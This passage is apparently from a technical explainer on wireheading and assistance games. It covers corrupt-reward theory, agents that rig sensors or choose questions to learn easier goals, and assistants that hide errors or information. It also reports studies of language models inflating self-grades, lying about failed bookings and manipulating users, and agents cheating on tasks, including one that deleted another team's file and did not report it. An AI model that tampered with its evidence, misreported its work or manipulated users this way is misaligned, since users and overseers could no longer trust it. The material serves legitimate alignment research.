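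Another reader disliked the reliance on a false observation and suggested a different fault, in which an automatic timer presses "dim" every evening and the assistant mistakes the timer for the person. A programmer could easily make this mistake, and the assistant has no built-in understanding of the difference between a person and a simple machine. The same reader thought that a human who acts against their own preferences would illustrate wireheading better than a camera that misreads them. Everitt agreed that much the same model would cover a person whose behaviour in one state resulted from drugs or propaganda. He preferred the sensory error because it does not require an irrational human and because he was interested in an agent that wireheads itself rather than the person. He also thought such errors plausible, since people can construct images that fool neural networks.

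A cautious designer might require several sources of evidence before the assistant trusts any conclusion about a state. This helps somewhat, but the sources can share a fault. If the cameras in the kitchen, hall and living room all run the same software, the logs from the three rooms will match when the rooms are dim, and all of them will be wrong.

It is debatable whether any of this is wireheading. Everitt and colleagues report that researchers were divided on whether assistance games are vulnerable to it. Some held that an agent that uses its observations only as evidence has no incentive to corrupt them. Others held that the agent still observes only a signal that depends on the reward function, and so is as exposed as any reinforcement learner. Everitt and colleagues think the example suggests that highly capable agents might find states in which all the evidence indicates that those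 states are excellent. They add that assistance games may be less vulnerable, because the example required a much more elaborate construction than the robot in the shower. The assistant with the light switch ended up where an assistant that wanted the log entries would also have stayed, although it never valued the entries for themselves and has not seized control of anything.

### Why no learner can cope with every kind of corruption

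The log in the dark kitchen is a special case of a more general problem. Everitt and colleagues define a corrupt reward Markov decision process as the list

$$\mu = \langle S, A, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle$$

$S$, $A$ and $T$ are the usual states, actions and transition probabilities. $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, $\dot{R}$ is the true reward function, and $C$ is the corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the observed reward $\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$. The agent sees the state and the observed reward. It knows that the process it is in belongs to some class $\mathcal{M}$, but not which process it is.

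Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its worst-case regret. If $G_t(\mu, \pi)$ is the true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect in $t$ steps, then

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) = \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \left[ \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu, \pi') - G_t(\mu, \pi) \right]$$

Their impossibility result concerns a class that contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function. For any policy $\pi$,

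$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check{\pi}} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check{\pi}, t)$$

The best policy's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst policy's worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann applied this theorem to irrational humans.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Replace the true reward function by $\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s)$, so that good states become bad ones, and replace the corruption function by $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. The two changes cancel in the observed reward:

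$$C^-_s(\dot{R}^-(s)) = C_s(1 - (1 - \dot{R}(s))) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

An agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves identically. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a higher true reward in one world means a lower one in the other.

Take the house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 when the robot bakes a cake. In one world the shower is worthless and the cake reading is correct. In the mirror world the shower reading is correct and cakes are worth only 0.2. Over 100 steps, the robot collects the following true rewards:

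| The robot spends its time | Shower worthless | Mirror world | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the shower | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| baking | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| half on each | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The robot can do no better against these two worlds than split its time, which gives it a worst-case regret of 40, half of 80. Baking is obviously the sensible choice to a person only because people know things about showers and cakes that the robot cannot learn from its sensor.

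Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because if corruption can take any form, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They note that a similar result holds when evidence about other states comes from sources such as human actions, because an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt. For example, software might always swap "made coffee" and "made tea".

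### Treating the signal as evidence is not enough

Real equipment is rarely corrupted in such a harmful way, so Everitt and colleagues also consider much easier worlds. In these the agent can reach any state and stay there, only a few states are corrupt, and there are many good states (for instance, at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least 0.5). They compare two agents that know all this, one that maximises the observed reward and one that maximises the true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence about it, as Russell recommends. They suggest that assistance games can be seen as a way to build the second kind of agent.

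Both can do almost as badly as possible. If $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, there are classes of such worlds in which the average regret per step of either agent approaches

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Suppose an environment has ten states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting every state, an agent that treats these rewards as evidence will usually settle on the state it considers most likely to be good. Say this is the state that shows 1. Now suppose that exactly two states are corrupt. The state that shows 1 is truly worth 0.1, and the state that shows 0.1 is truly worth 1. The agent sees the same rewards it would see if they were all accurate, so it makes the same choice and gets 0.9 less than it could at every step.

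This limits what Russell's argument can establish. Treating a signal as a report about the reward removes the agent's motive for seizing it, but the agent also needs a way to tell when the report is wrong. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do this when it learns about each state from enough other states, which they call decoupled feedback. Still, the theorem describes the worst world in the class, not a typical one. In the ten-state example, the agent would do well if swaps of this kind were rare, and it has no better choice given what it knows.

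The failure of the agent that maximises observed reward is easy to reproduce in a simulation on a small grid. Everitt and colleagues gave goal tiles a true reward of 0.9, empty tiles 0.1, and one corrupt tile a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. They ran a standard reinforcement learner 100 times, for a million steps each. It spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, so its observed reward averaged 0.924 and its true reward 0.0092.

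### Choosing what to see

So far the errors in the evidence have come from faulty equipment. A learner that treats its signal as evidence can also corrupt it on purpose, as Everitt and Hutter show in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their model describes an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state $s$. A person with the true reward function $u^*$ (the paper calls it a utility function) looks at this state and produces an inner reward, $\check{r} = u^*(s)$. The agent never sees the inner reward. It sees

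$$r = d_s(\check{r})$$

where $d_s$, the delusion function, describes what the agent's sensors do to the number on the way. If the sensors work, $d_s$ returns the number unchanged. If the agent has rewired them to report 1 all the time, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the person thinks. This is the corruption function again, except that the agent's own action now determines it.

The agent has beliefs $B$ about what will happen and beliefs $C$ about what the person wants ($C$ here is not the corruption function). $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of then observing reward $r$. $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the true reward function. These priors imply $C(r \mid s)$, the total probability of the reward functions that give state $s$ the value $r$.

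With working sensors, $B$ and $C$ should agree about which rewards to expect, but with rewired sensors they differ. The agent knows that the sensor will report 1, so $B(r = 1 \mid s)$ is close to 1. But if the agent assigns only a third of its probability to reward functions that value this state at 1, $C(r = 1 \mid s)$ is $\tfrac{1}{3}$.

After seeing a reward, the agent updates by Bayes' theorem:

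$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s) = r]}{C(r \mid s)}$$

The square bracket is 1 if the reward function $u$ gives the state $s$ the value $r$, and 0 if it does not. The formula treats the observed reward as though it were the inner reward, which is harmless as long as the sensors work. Under these updated beliefs, the state is worth the average

$$m(s, r) = \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

and the agent values an action by the average it expects to end up with:

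$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, m(s, r)$$

This looks quite different from maximising a signal, since the agent averages over what the person might want. But consider $m(s, r)$. Once the agent has seen $r$ in state $s$, the only reward functions left are those with $u(s) = r$. Every one of them gives the state the value $r$, so their average is $r$ too, however the probability is divided among them:

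$$m(s, r) = r$$

Putting $r$ back into the formula for the value gives

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, r$$

which is the expected reward signal. An agent that learns about the person's wishes in this way, with no further constraint, makes exactly the choices of an ordinary reinforcement learner, and so it has the same reason to rewire its sensors.

### A chess player that prefers to lose

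Everitt and Hutter work through a case with a chess-playing agent. It can bring about a neutral position or lose the game, and it can also set its sensor however it likes. It considers two reward functions:

| Reward function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Under the agent's prior, losing has an expected value of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent ought to avoid losing.

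Suppose, however, that the agent loses and also fixes the sensor at 1. Only $u_2$ gives a loss the value 1, so after reading its sensor the agent will be certain that $u_2$ is correct. The agent foresees this when it plans, so losing with a rigged sensor has a value of 1 and is the best action available. By taking this action, the agent chooses evidence that favours the reward function it can most easily satisfy.

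This differs from the assistant in the earlier assistance-game example, which forced its log to show "A" and then mistook the entry for an honest one. That assistant expected to do well only because it failed to notice the problem. The chess player predicts the rigged reading correctly with $B$, and then plans to be persuaded by it. A consistent Bayesian could not do this, because it must expect its beliefs to stay where they are on average:

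$$C(u) = \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* compares this to checking a fridge for milk, where seeing milk should convince you that there is some, but deciding to look should not. The chess player breaks this rule because the probability of $u_2$ is $\tfrac{1}{3}$ beforehand and certain to be 1 afterwards. To prevent this, the paper permits only actions for which $B$ and $C$ agree about which rewards to expect.

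The incentive to rig sensors could be blamed on bad agent design, since an agent with a correct model of how its sensors turn inner rewards into observed ones would know that it can learn nothing from a rigged reading. Everitt and Hutter agree that such a model would probably solve the problem directly, but they fear it will be too hard to specify in most settings, particularly when the agent represents the world in a form its designers cannot read, such as the internal state of a neural network. Fixing the design therefore runs into the same difficulty as assistance games, which is specifying how observations arise.

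### The same incentive with a log of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning fits this framework if the observation $r$ is a human action instead of a number, and $C(r \mid s, u)$ is the probability that a person with reward function $u$ takes that action in state $s$. The agent is then no longer exactly equivalent to a reward maximiser, because an action is not an amount of reward. But Everitt and Hutter expect the same incentive to tamper, since an agent that learns from any such signal could alter it to learn an easier goal.

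Suppose the household assistant has logged one coffee, so the probability that the person prefers tea is 0.27, and then the coffee runs out. Serving tea has an expected value of 1.27, because tea is worth 2 to someone who prefers it and 1 to someone who doesn't. If the assistant first writes ten entries of "made tea" and updates on them as if they were real observations, the probability that the person prefers tea rises to 0.9999. The expected value of serving tea rises to almost 2, even though the person gets the same cup of tea.

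Here the assistant does not value the log entries themselves. Everitt and Hutter call this indirect wireheading, in which the agent alters its evidence so that an easier reward function seems correct. In direct wireheading, the agent's reward function gives high value to the altered evidence itself, as Cohen's proximal hypothesis does. An assistant might avoid direct wireheading because its designers excluded all such reward functions from its candidates. It could still wirehead indirectly, even if its only candidates were two ordinary preferences about drinks.

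Whether a real system would do this depends on how it plans. An assistant that treats the log as fixed data and chooses only which drink to serve does not consider how its actions affect its future beliefs. The incentive appears when the assistant plans ahead for what it will learn, but the same planning also leads it to ask useful questions.

### Language models that grade themselves

In a November 2025 experiment, Africa and Ting put trained systems in a simpler version of this position by having Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B grade their own answers. The grade was the reward in the "selfgrade" condition and had no effect on the reward in the "honest" condition. Both conditions used the same two-step prompt, first for an answer and then for a grade from 0 to 1, so any extra grade inflation in the selfgrade condition must come from the link between grade and reward, not from the act of grading.

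The models had three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples of each task. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, subtracting a running average of past rewards from each reward so that only better-than-usual results strengthened the behaviour.

This would produce inflated grades. For example, if the running average is 0.6, an output that ends with a grade of 0.9 has an advantage of 0.3, so training makes both the answer and the high grade more likely, even if the answer is wrong. An output that ends with a grade of 0.5 has an advantage of −0.1 and becomes less likely, even if the answer is right. Once nearly every grade is close to the maximum, the advantages shrink towards zero and the model has little left to learn from.

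The size of the effect depended on the task. The large gaps between grades and measured quality described earlier were for summaries, while the selfgrade gap on film reviews was only about 0.20. In the honest condition, the gap was close to zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Africa and Ting suggest that inflating grades becomes worthwhile sooner on an ambiguous task because honest work is less certain to be rewarded.

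The figures for summaries need care because Africa and Ting measured quality with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly, so a model that graded it highly would not necessarily be overconfident. Part of the gap in the honest condition may come from this. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable, since both used the same measure.

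Both models inflated their grades in the selfgrade condition, but Llama mostly abandoned the tasks while Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting conclude that a capable model may treat doing the tasks and inflating its grades as separate sources of reward. Their wording suggests that the model plans, which the experiment cannot establish. REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's argument applies to, would make a model more likely to give itself high grades even if it had no notion of reward.

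The experiment is limited because both models are small by current standards and writing a high number is about the simplest manipulation possible. Africa and Ting also warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation better, because such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

### How often current agents cheat

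More recent tests cover far more capable systems. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

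Older or cheaper models can do much worse. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a cheating rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and notes that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

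Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare because each organisation defines cheating differently. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of an evaluation or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions. Since this monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

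How often agents cheat also depends heavily on their circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An agent could reasonably take an accepted cheat as evidence of what its users will tolerate. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which is hard to explain as a sensible inference about what anyone wanted.

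These figures measure how often an agent cheats, not how well it infers preferences. In these tests the agent has written instructions and an automated check, and it may understand what the user wants but exploit the check anyway. An assistant that misreads a log may instead do its best to satisfy a preference the person doesn't have. A low cheating rate is therefore no evidence that a model would notice that "pressed dim" meant "pressed brighten". To test that, an experimenter would have to hide the person's preference from the system, let it learn the preference from recorded behaviour, corrupt part of the record, and measure how much the person loses. To test for deliberate tampering too, they would have to give the system a way to edit the record.

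## How an assistant can influence the evidence it learns from

An accurate log can still mislead if the assistant influenced what the person did. Suppose the household assistant puts the coffee on a shelf that the person can't reach. The person makes tea, the software correctly records "made tea", and an assistant that doesn't allow for the shelf becomes more confident that the person prefers tea. The assistant could also influence what the person knows when they choose, how they answer its questions, or what they come to want.

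An assistant might influence the evidence it learns from on purpose. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that learning new values can conflict with acting on current ones, which gives an agent a reason to manipulate what it learns.

### Choosing the question that gives the easier goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child does not know whether the right reward function favours becoming a banker or a doctor, and adopts the function that matches the parent's answer. Banking is easier, so the child can expect a reward of 10 under the banker function and only 1 under the doctor function.

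Suppose the mother will say "banker" with probability 0.9 and the father with probability 0.2. Asking the mother gives an expected reward of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1$, and asking the father gives $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.8$. A child who wants the highest expected reward will ask the mother, whichever career is right.

This breaks the rule that a rational learner must expect its beliefs to stay the same on average. If the child asks the mother, its probability that banking is the right goal will average $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$ after the answer. If it asks the father, the average will be 0.2. The child's current probability can't equal both, so at least one of the questions breaks the rule. The chess player broke the same rule by rigging its sensor, but the child does so without tampering with anything, since both parents answer freely and it hears them correctly.

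The child's mistake is to treat the mother's answer as final. If the child knew that she says "banker" 90% of the time whichever career is right, then by Bayes' theorem her answer would not change the probability that banking is right, and the child would gain nothing by asking her.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over everything it might observe. A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, so that its actions affect only how much it finds out:

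$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and $\mu$ is a world the agent might be in, including how each parent would answer. If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals which world the child is in.

An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but an agent can sometimes manipulate a process that isn't riggable. For example, a coin toss might decide which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of 0.5 either way, so the process is not riggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than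 winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lay just above the starting square, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lay just below it. The father stood one square to the left and the mother two squares to the right. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The right career was the one the mother would name. One agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, while a comparison agent always aimed for the right career.

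| What the parents would say | What the first agent learned to do | Reward by its own estimate | True reward | Comparison agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Ask the father, who is nearer, and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

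In the first case, the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing it would settle the goal. Going straight to the money would have been better under either reward function. In the second case, which is more worrying, the agent didn't ask because asking would have left it with the harder goal. Without an answer, its goal remained an even mixture of the two reward functions, under which the money was worth 5.

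Designers can't easily avoid this. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, and someone who hopes to correct the agent's mistakes would want to do that.

### Whether an assistance game can be rigged

Armstrong warned that an assistant might give someone heroin if it assumed that people are rational apart from random mistakes, because the person would then ask for more. In a 2020 reply to Armstrong's forum post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, Shah argued that the reward function in a true assistance game exists before the assistant acts, so the assistant can discover it but not choose it.

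Shah agreed that this could happen if designers used a fixed method to estimate preferences and trained a separate part of the system to score well by those estimates, because that part would learn to manipulate the estimates. In an assistance game, however, a single reasoner chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under its prior, so its beliefs follow the rule by construction. If it knows that anyone would ask for more heroin after a dose, it learns no more from the request than from a log entry it forced.

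If its model of humans is wrong, such an assistant might still give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, and then misinterpret their response. The assistant that built the manipulative house made this kind of mistake. Shah's point was that such an assistant would not give someone heroin to get itself an easier goal.

A participant in an earlier forum discussion, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, put the argument as a dilemma. An assistant that knows its action caused the person's words won't take them as evidence of what the person wants, while one that doesn't know has no reason to act in order to elicit them. The participant could not construct a Bayesian agent that fell between these two cases. The reply was that a bad model of humans can produce much the same behaviour. For example, someone threatened with a gun will say they are perfectly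 happy if told to, and an assistant that assumes people are rational and truthful will conclude that they enjoy being threatened.

Armstrong's longer answer, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, argues that the difficulty moves to the assumptions that link behaviour to reward. Someone who keeps ordering the same dish at a restaurant and recommends it to friends probably likes it, but the same behaviour is much weaker evidence if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. Someone has to give the assistant assumptions that distinguish these cases.

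Armstrong then returns to the heroin example. Suppose the assistant works out, without giving the person any heroin, that they would refuse it now but would ask for more after a dose. If it assumes that people know their own reward function and act on it, it needs a reward function that explains both facts. It might give the first dose a value of −1 and every later dose a value of 10. The best plan would then be to force the first dose on the person. The assistant has not broken any rule of probability, because it predicted both responses before it acted.

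Ruling out reward functions that depend on circumstances would also rule out ordinary preferences, such as wanting food when hungry but not when full. But even a reasonable condition can create an incentive to manipulate. If an operation is good for a patient only when they consent, the assistant has a reason to talk them into it.

The two ended up largely in agreement. Shah had claimed only that the best policy for an assistance game does not rig the learning relative to that game's own prior, and accepted that a bad prior or human model could still lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong replied that a procedure can look like updating a prior and still be riggable, for example if an assistant starts with even odds and then believes whatever the programmer says. Shah's narrower claim seems right, and it means the assistant has one less motive for manipulation. But if the assistant has the wrong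 human model, the person may still get the heroin.

### When a perfectly aligned assistant hides information

An assistant can also influence what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the person's reward function would ever reduce the information the person gets. They define an action as interfering with observations if another available action would give the person a more informative observation, with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. One observation is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other by discarding or scrambling information, without knowing anything else about the world.

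Sometimes the best assistant reveals more than it has to. In one example, an assistant installs software that a person needs for an experiment. The installation works half the time, and the computer keeps no log unless the assistant turns logging on. Running the experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.5. Without a log, the person should therefore skip the experiment and get 0. With a log, they can skip it when the installation fails and run it when the installation succeeds, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this exposes its failures.

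Interfering with what a person sees can be right if the assistant knows something the person doesn't. Suppose a person looks at a list of ten versions of a program, some of them unavailable. The assistant knows which versions will work with the person's other software, but it can only remove versions from the list. It should remove the incompatible ones so that the person installs one that works. Each removal counts as interference because it leaves the person with less information about which versions are available.

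But someone who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shorter list that every version on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, judged by what someone who knows that policy can learn. The assistant also doesn't need to remove anything if it has no private information or can tell the person what it knows. In practice, communication takes time and people can misunderstand it.

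A person's ordinary choices may also fail to reveal what the assistant needs to know. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers that differ only in the brand of processor, and getting the preferred brand is worth 1. Later, the assistant must choose for them between a graphics computer and an ordinary one, and getting that right is worth 10. If the assistant makes one of the first two computers look like a graphics computer, the person's choice will reveal which kind they prefer. With all preferences equally likely, describing the computers correctly earns $1 + 5 = 6$ on average, because the assistant has to guess in the later choice. The false description earns $0.5 + 10 = 10.5$ on average, because the person gets the preferred brand only half the time but the assistant then makes the right later choice.

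The person could remove this incentive by using the choice of brand as a code for the more important preference, but hardly anyone would think to do this. Letting the person and the assistant communicate freely with each other also removes the incentive, and is more realistic.

Human error can give the assistant a reason to interfere even when neither side has private information. Suppose a person must pick one of two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its expected value is 4. With $\alpha = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational person who reads the manual gets

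$$\frac{1}{2} \times 7 \times \frac{e^7}{e^7 + 1} + \frac{1}{2} \times 1 \times \frac{e}{e+1} \approx 3.86$$

and one who reads the summary gets $4e^4/(e^4+1) \approx 3.93$, so the assistant should withhold the manual. Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long document, but its length plays no part in the calculation. The manual does harm because it sometimes reveals that little is at stake, and a Boltzmann-rational person then picks the worse setting 27% of the time. A person who never made mistakes would get 4 either way, which removes the incentive. It also disappears if the person chooses almost at random, since the manual then helps slightly.

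Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products, and can hide products so that the person won't choose them. They used 30,000 trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting.

For two extreme kinds of person, the averages follow directly from the rules. Suppose the assistant sees the second quality of two products and hides the products it expects to be worst:

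| Products hidden | Person picks at random from the rest | Person picks the one that looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The simulations showed the same pattern. With the least reliable person, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant making the choice itself. With a more reliable person, hiding too many products wasted what the person knew. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the payoff.

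None of this is wireheading, because the assistant hides information to raise the person's true reward and would gain nothing from merely appearing to succeed. A person who knows the assistant's policy can also still form accurate beliefs about the world, though these may be less certain, so Emmons and colleagues call the behaviour interference instead of deception. Hiding information is therefore not enough to show that an assistant has the wrong goal.

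### When training rewards what looks good

Developers commonly train chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the system to do what the program predicts people will prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the people comparing behaviour see only part of what the system did.

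In their main example, an assistant installs two pieces of software. The first installation succeeds, which is worth 1, and the second fails, which is worth −5. The total is −4, but if the assistant hides the error message, the person sees only the success and may value the work at 1. With $\alpha = 1$, they will prefer the version with the hidden error with probability

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.993$$

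Training on such comparisons teaches the system to hide errors, whereas the assistant in Emmons and colleagues' example turned logging on. RLHF rewards the system for a person's good opinion of its work, while in an assistance game that opinion matters only because it affects what the person does next.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system makes people overestimate its work by more than they would under the truly best policy, so its work looks better to them. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the system sacrifices true reward to stop people underestimating it. A doctoral student does this by spending an hour with a supervisor on last week's work when 15 minutes would have been enough, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that when the state of the world fully determines what people see, a policy that looks best but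 is not truly best must show at least one of these faults.

A person who suspects hidden errors gives the system less reason to hide them, but too much suspicion encourages overjustification. The learner could instead allow for what the person can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four simulated cases, and it found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case also fitted other reward functions. This ambiguity can remain even if the learner knows exactly what the person believes. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, the person's feedback can't show how much they mind the messages being switched off.

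Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model can learn to influence the users who rate it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, the model advised users tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. It learned to encourage those who would reward encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users, while still giving the others sensible advice.

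The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data did little to stop the harmful advice but made the models look safer on standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

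The thumbs-up in these experiments accurately recorded what the user did, but the model had manipulated the user beforehand. Williams and colleagues admit that some of their simulated users were unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour, but all of them are weak by current standards. The experiments therefore show that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common it is in current products.

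### When the assistant changes what the person wants

An assistant could also change the preferences it is trying to learn. If the household assistant serves coffee every morning until a tea drinker comes to prefer it, the log will correctly show someone who prefers coffee. The original assistance game leaves this out, because its $\theta$ never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change from step to step, with probabilities

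$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

that depend on the assistant's action $a_t$. The assistant then needs a rule for deciding which $\theta$ should judge its actions.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system showed him some. Bob values the first showing at −100 and each later one at 100. If each action counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, showing conspiracy theories for $n$ steps is worth

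$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

If doing nothing is worth 0, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the better plan when $n > 2$. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

To prevent this kind of manipulation, Russell proposed judging everything by the person's original reward function. That protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he already believes in them when the assistant arrives, the assistant should keep showing them to him forever under this rule, even if he would later have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot that followed the rule might keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because the patient approved of them at the start.

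We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are acceptable. Armstrong imagines a person who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Gently persuading them to try some seems fine, while giving them heroin does not, although in both cases the person ends up glad to have something they first refused. Shah agreed that this was a challenge assistance games "don't even come close to addressing".

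Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either gave the assistant reasons to influence people in unwanted ways or made it so cautious that in many situations it could only do nothing. The researchers suspect that no rule will give a definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

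## What changes when the assistant is only approximately optimal

Even if people agreed on whose preferences should count, the household assistant would still have to estimate them and act on them with limited data and computing power. It can go wrong in three ways. The reward functions it starts with or learns may be wrong. It may update its beliefs badly, for example by keeping only the most likely reward function. Or it may plan badly, by overlooking an option or not looking far enough ahead. The theorems about assistance games assume an assistant that makes none of these errors. Whether small errors do the person only a little harm depends on where they occur.

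### Why a small average error can cause a large loss

Suppose the assistant can put the house into any of 1,000 states and keep it there. Its learned reward is exactly right in 999 of them, where the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the last state, the assistant has tampered with the log, and the learned reward is 10 although the true reward is 0. The average error is only $10/1000 = 0.01$, which most designers would accept. But the assistant chooses the tampered state because its learned reward is the highest, so the person gets a reward of 0.

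A limit on the largest error would have prevented this. If the learned reward were never wrong by more than 0.01, the state that looked best could be at most 0.02 worse than the one that was best. A limit on the average gives no such protection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method used to train chatbots, therefore measures the harm by

$$u(x, \hat{y}(x)) - \max_y u(x, y)$$

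where $x$ is a request, $u$ is the true worth of an answer, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the answer that the learned reward rates highest. In the house this comes to $0 - 1 = -1$, however accurate the other 999 estimates are.

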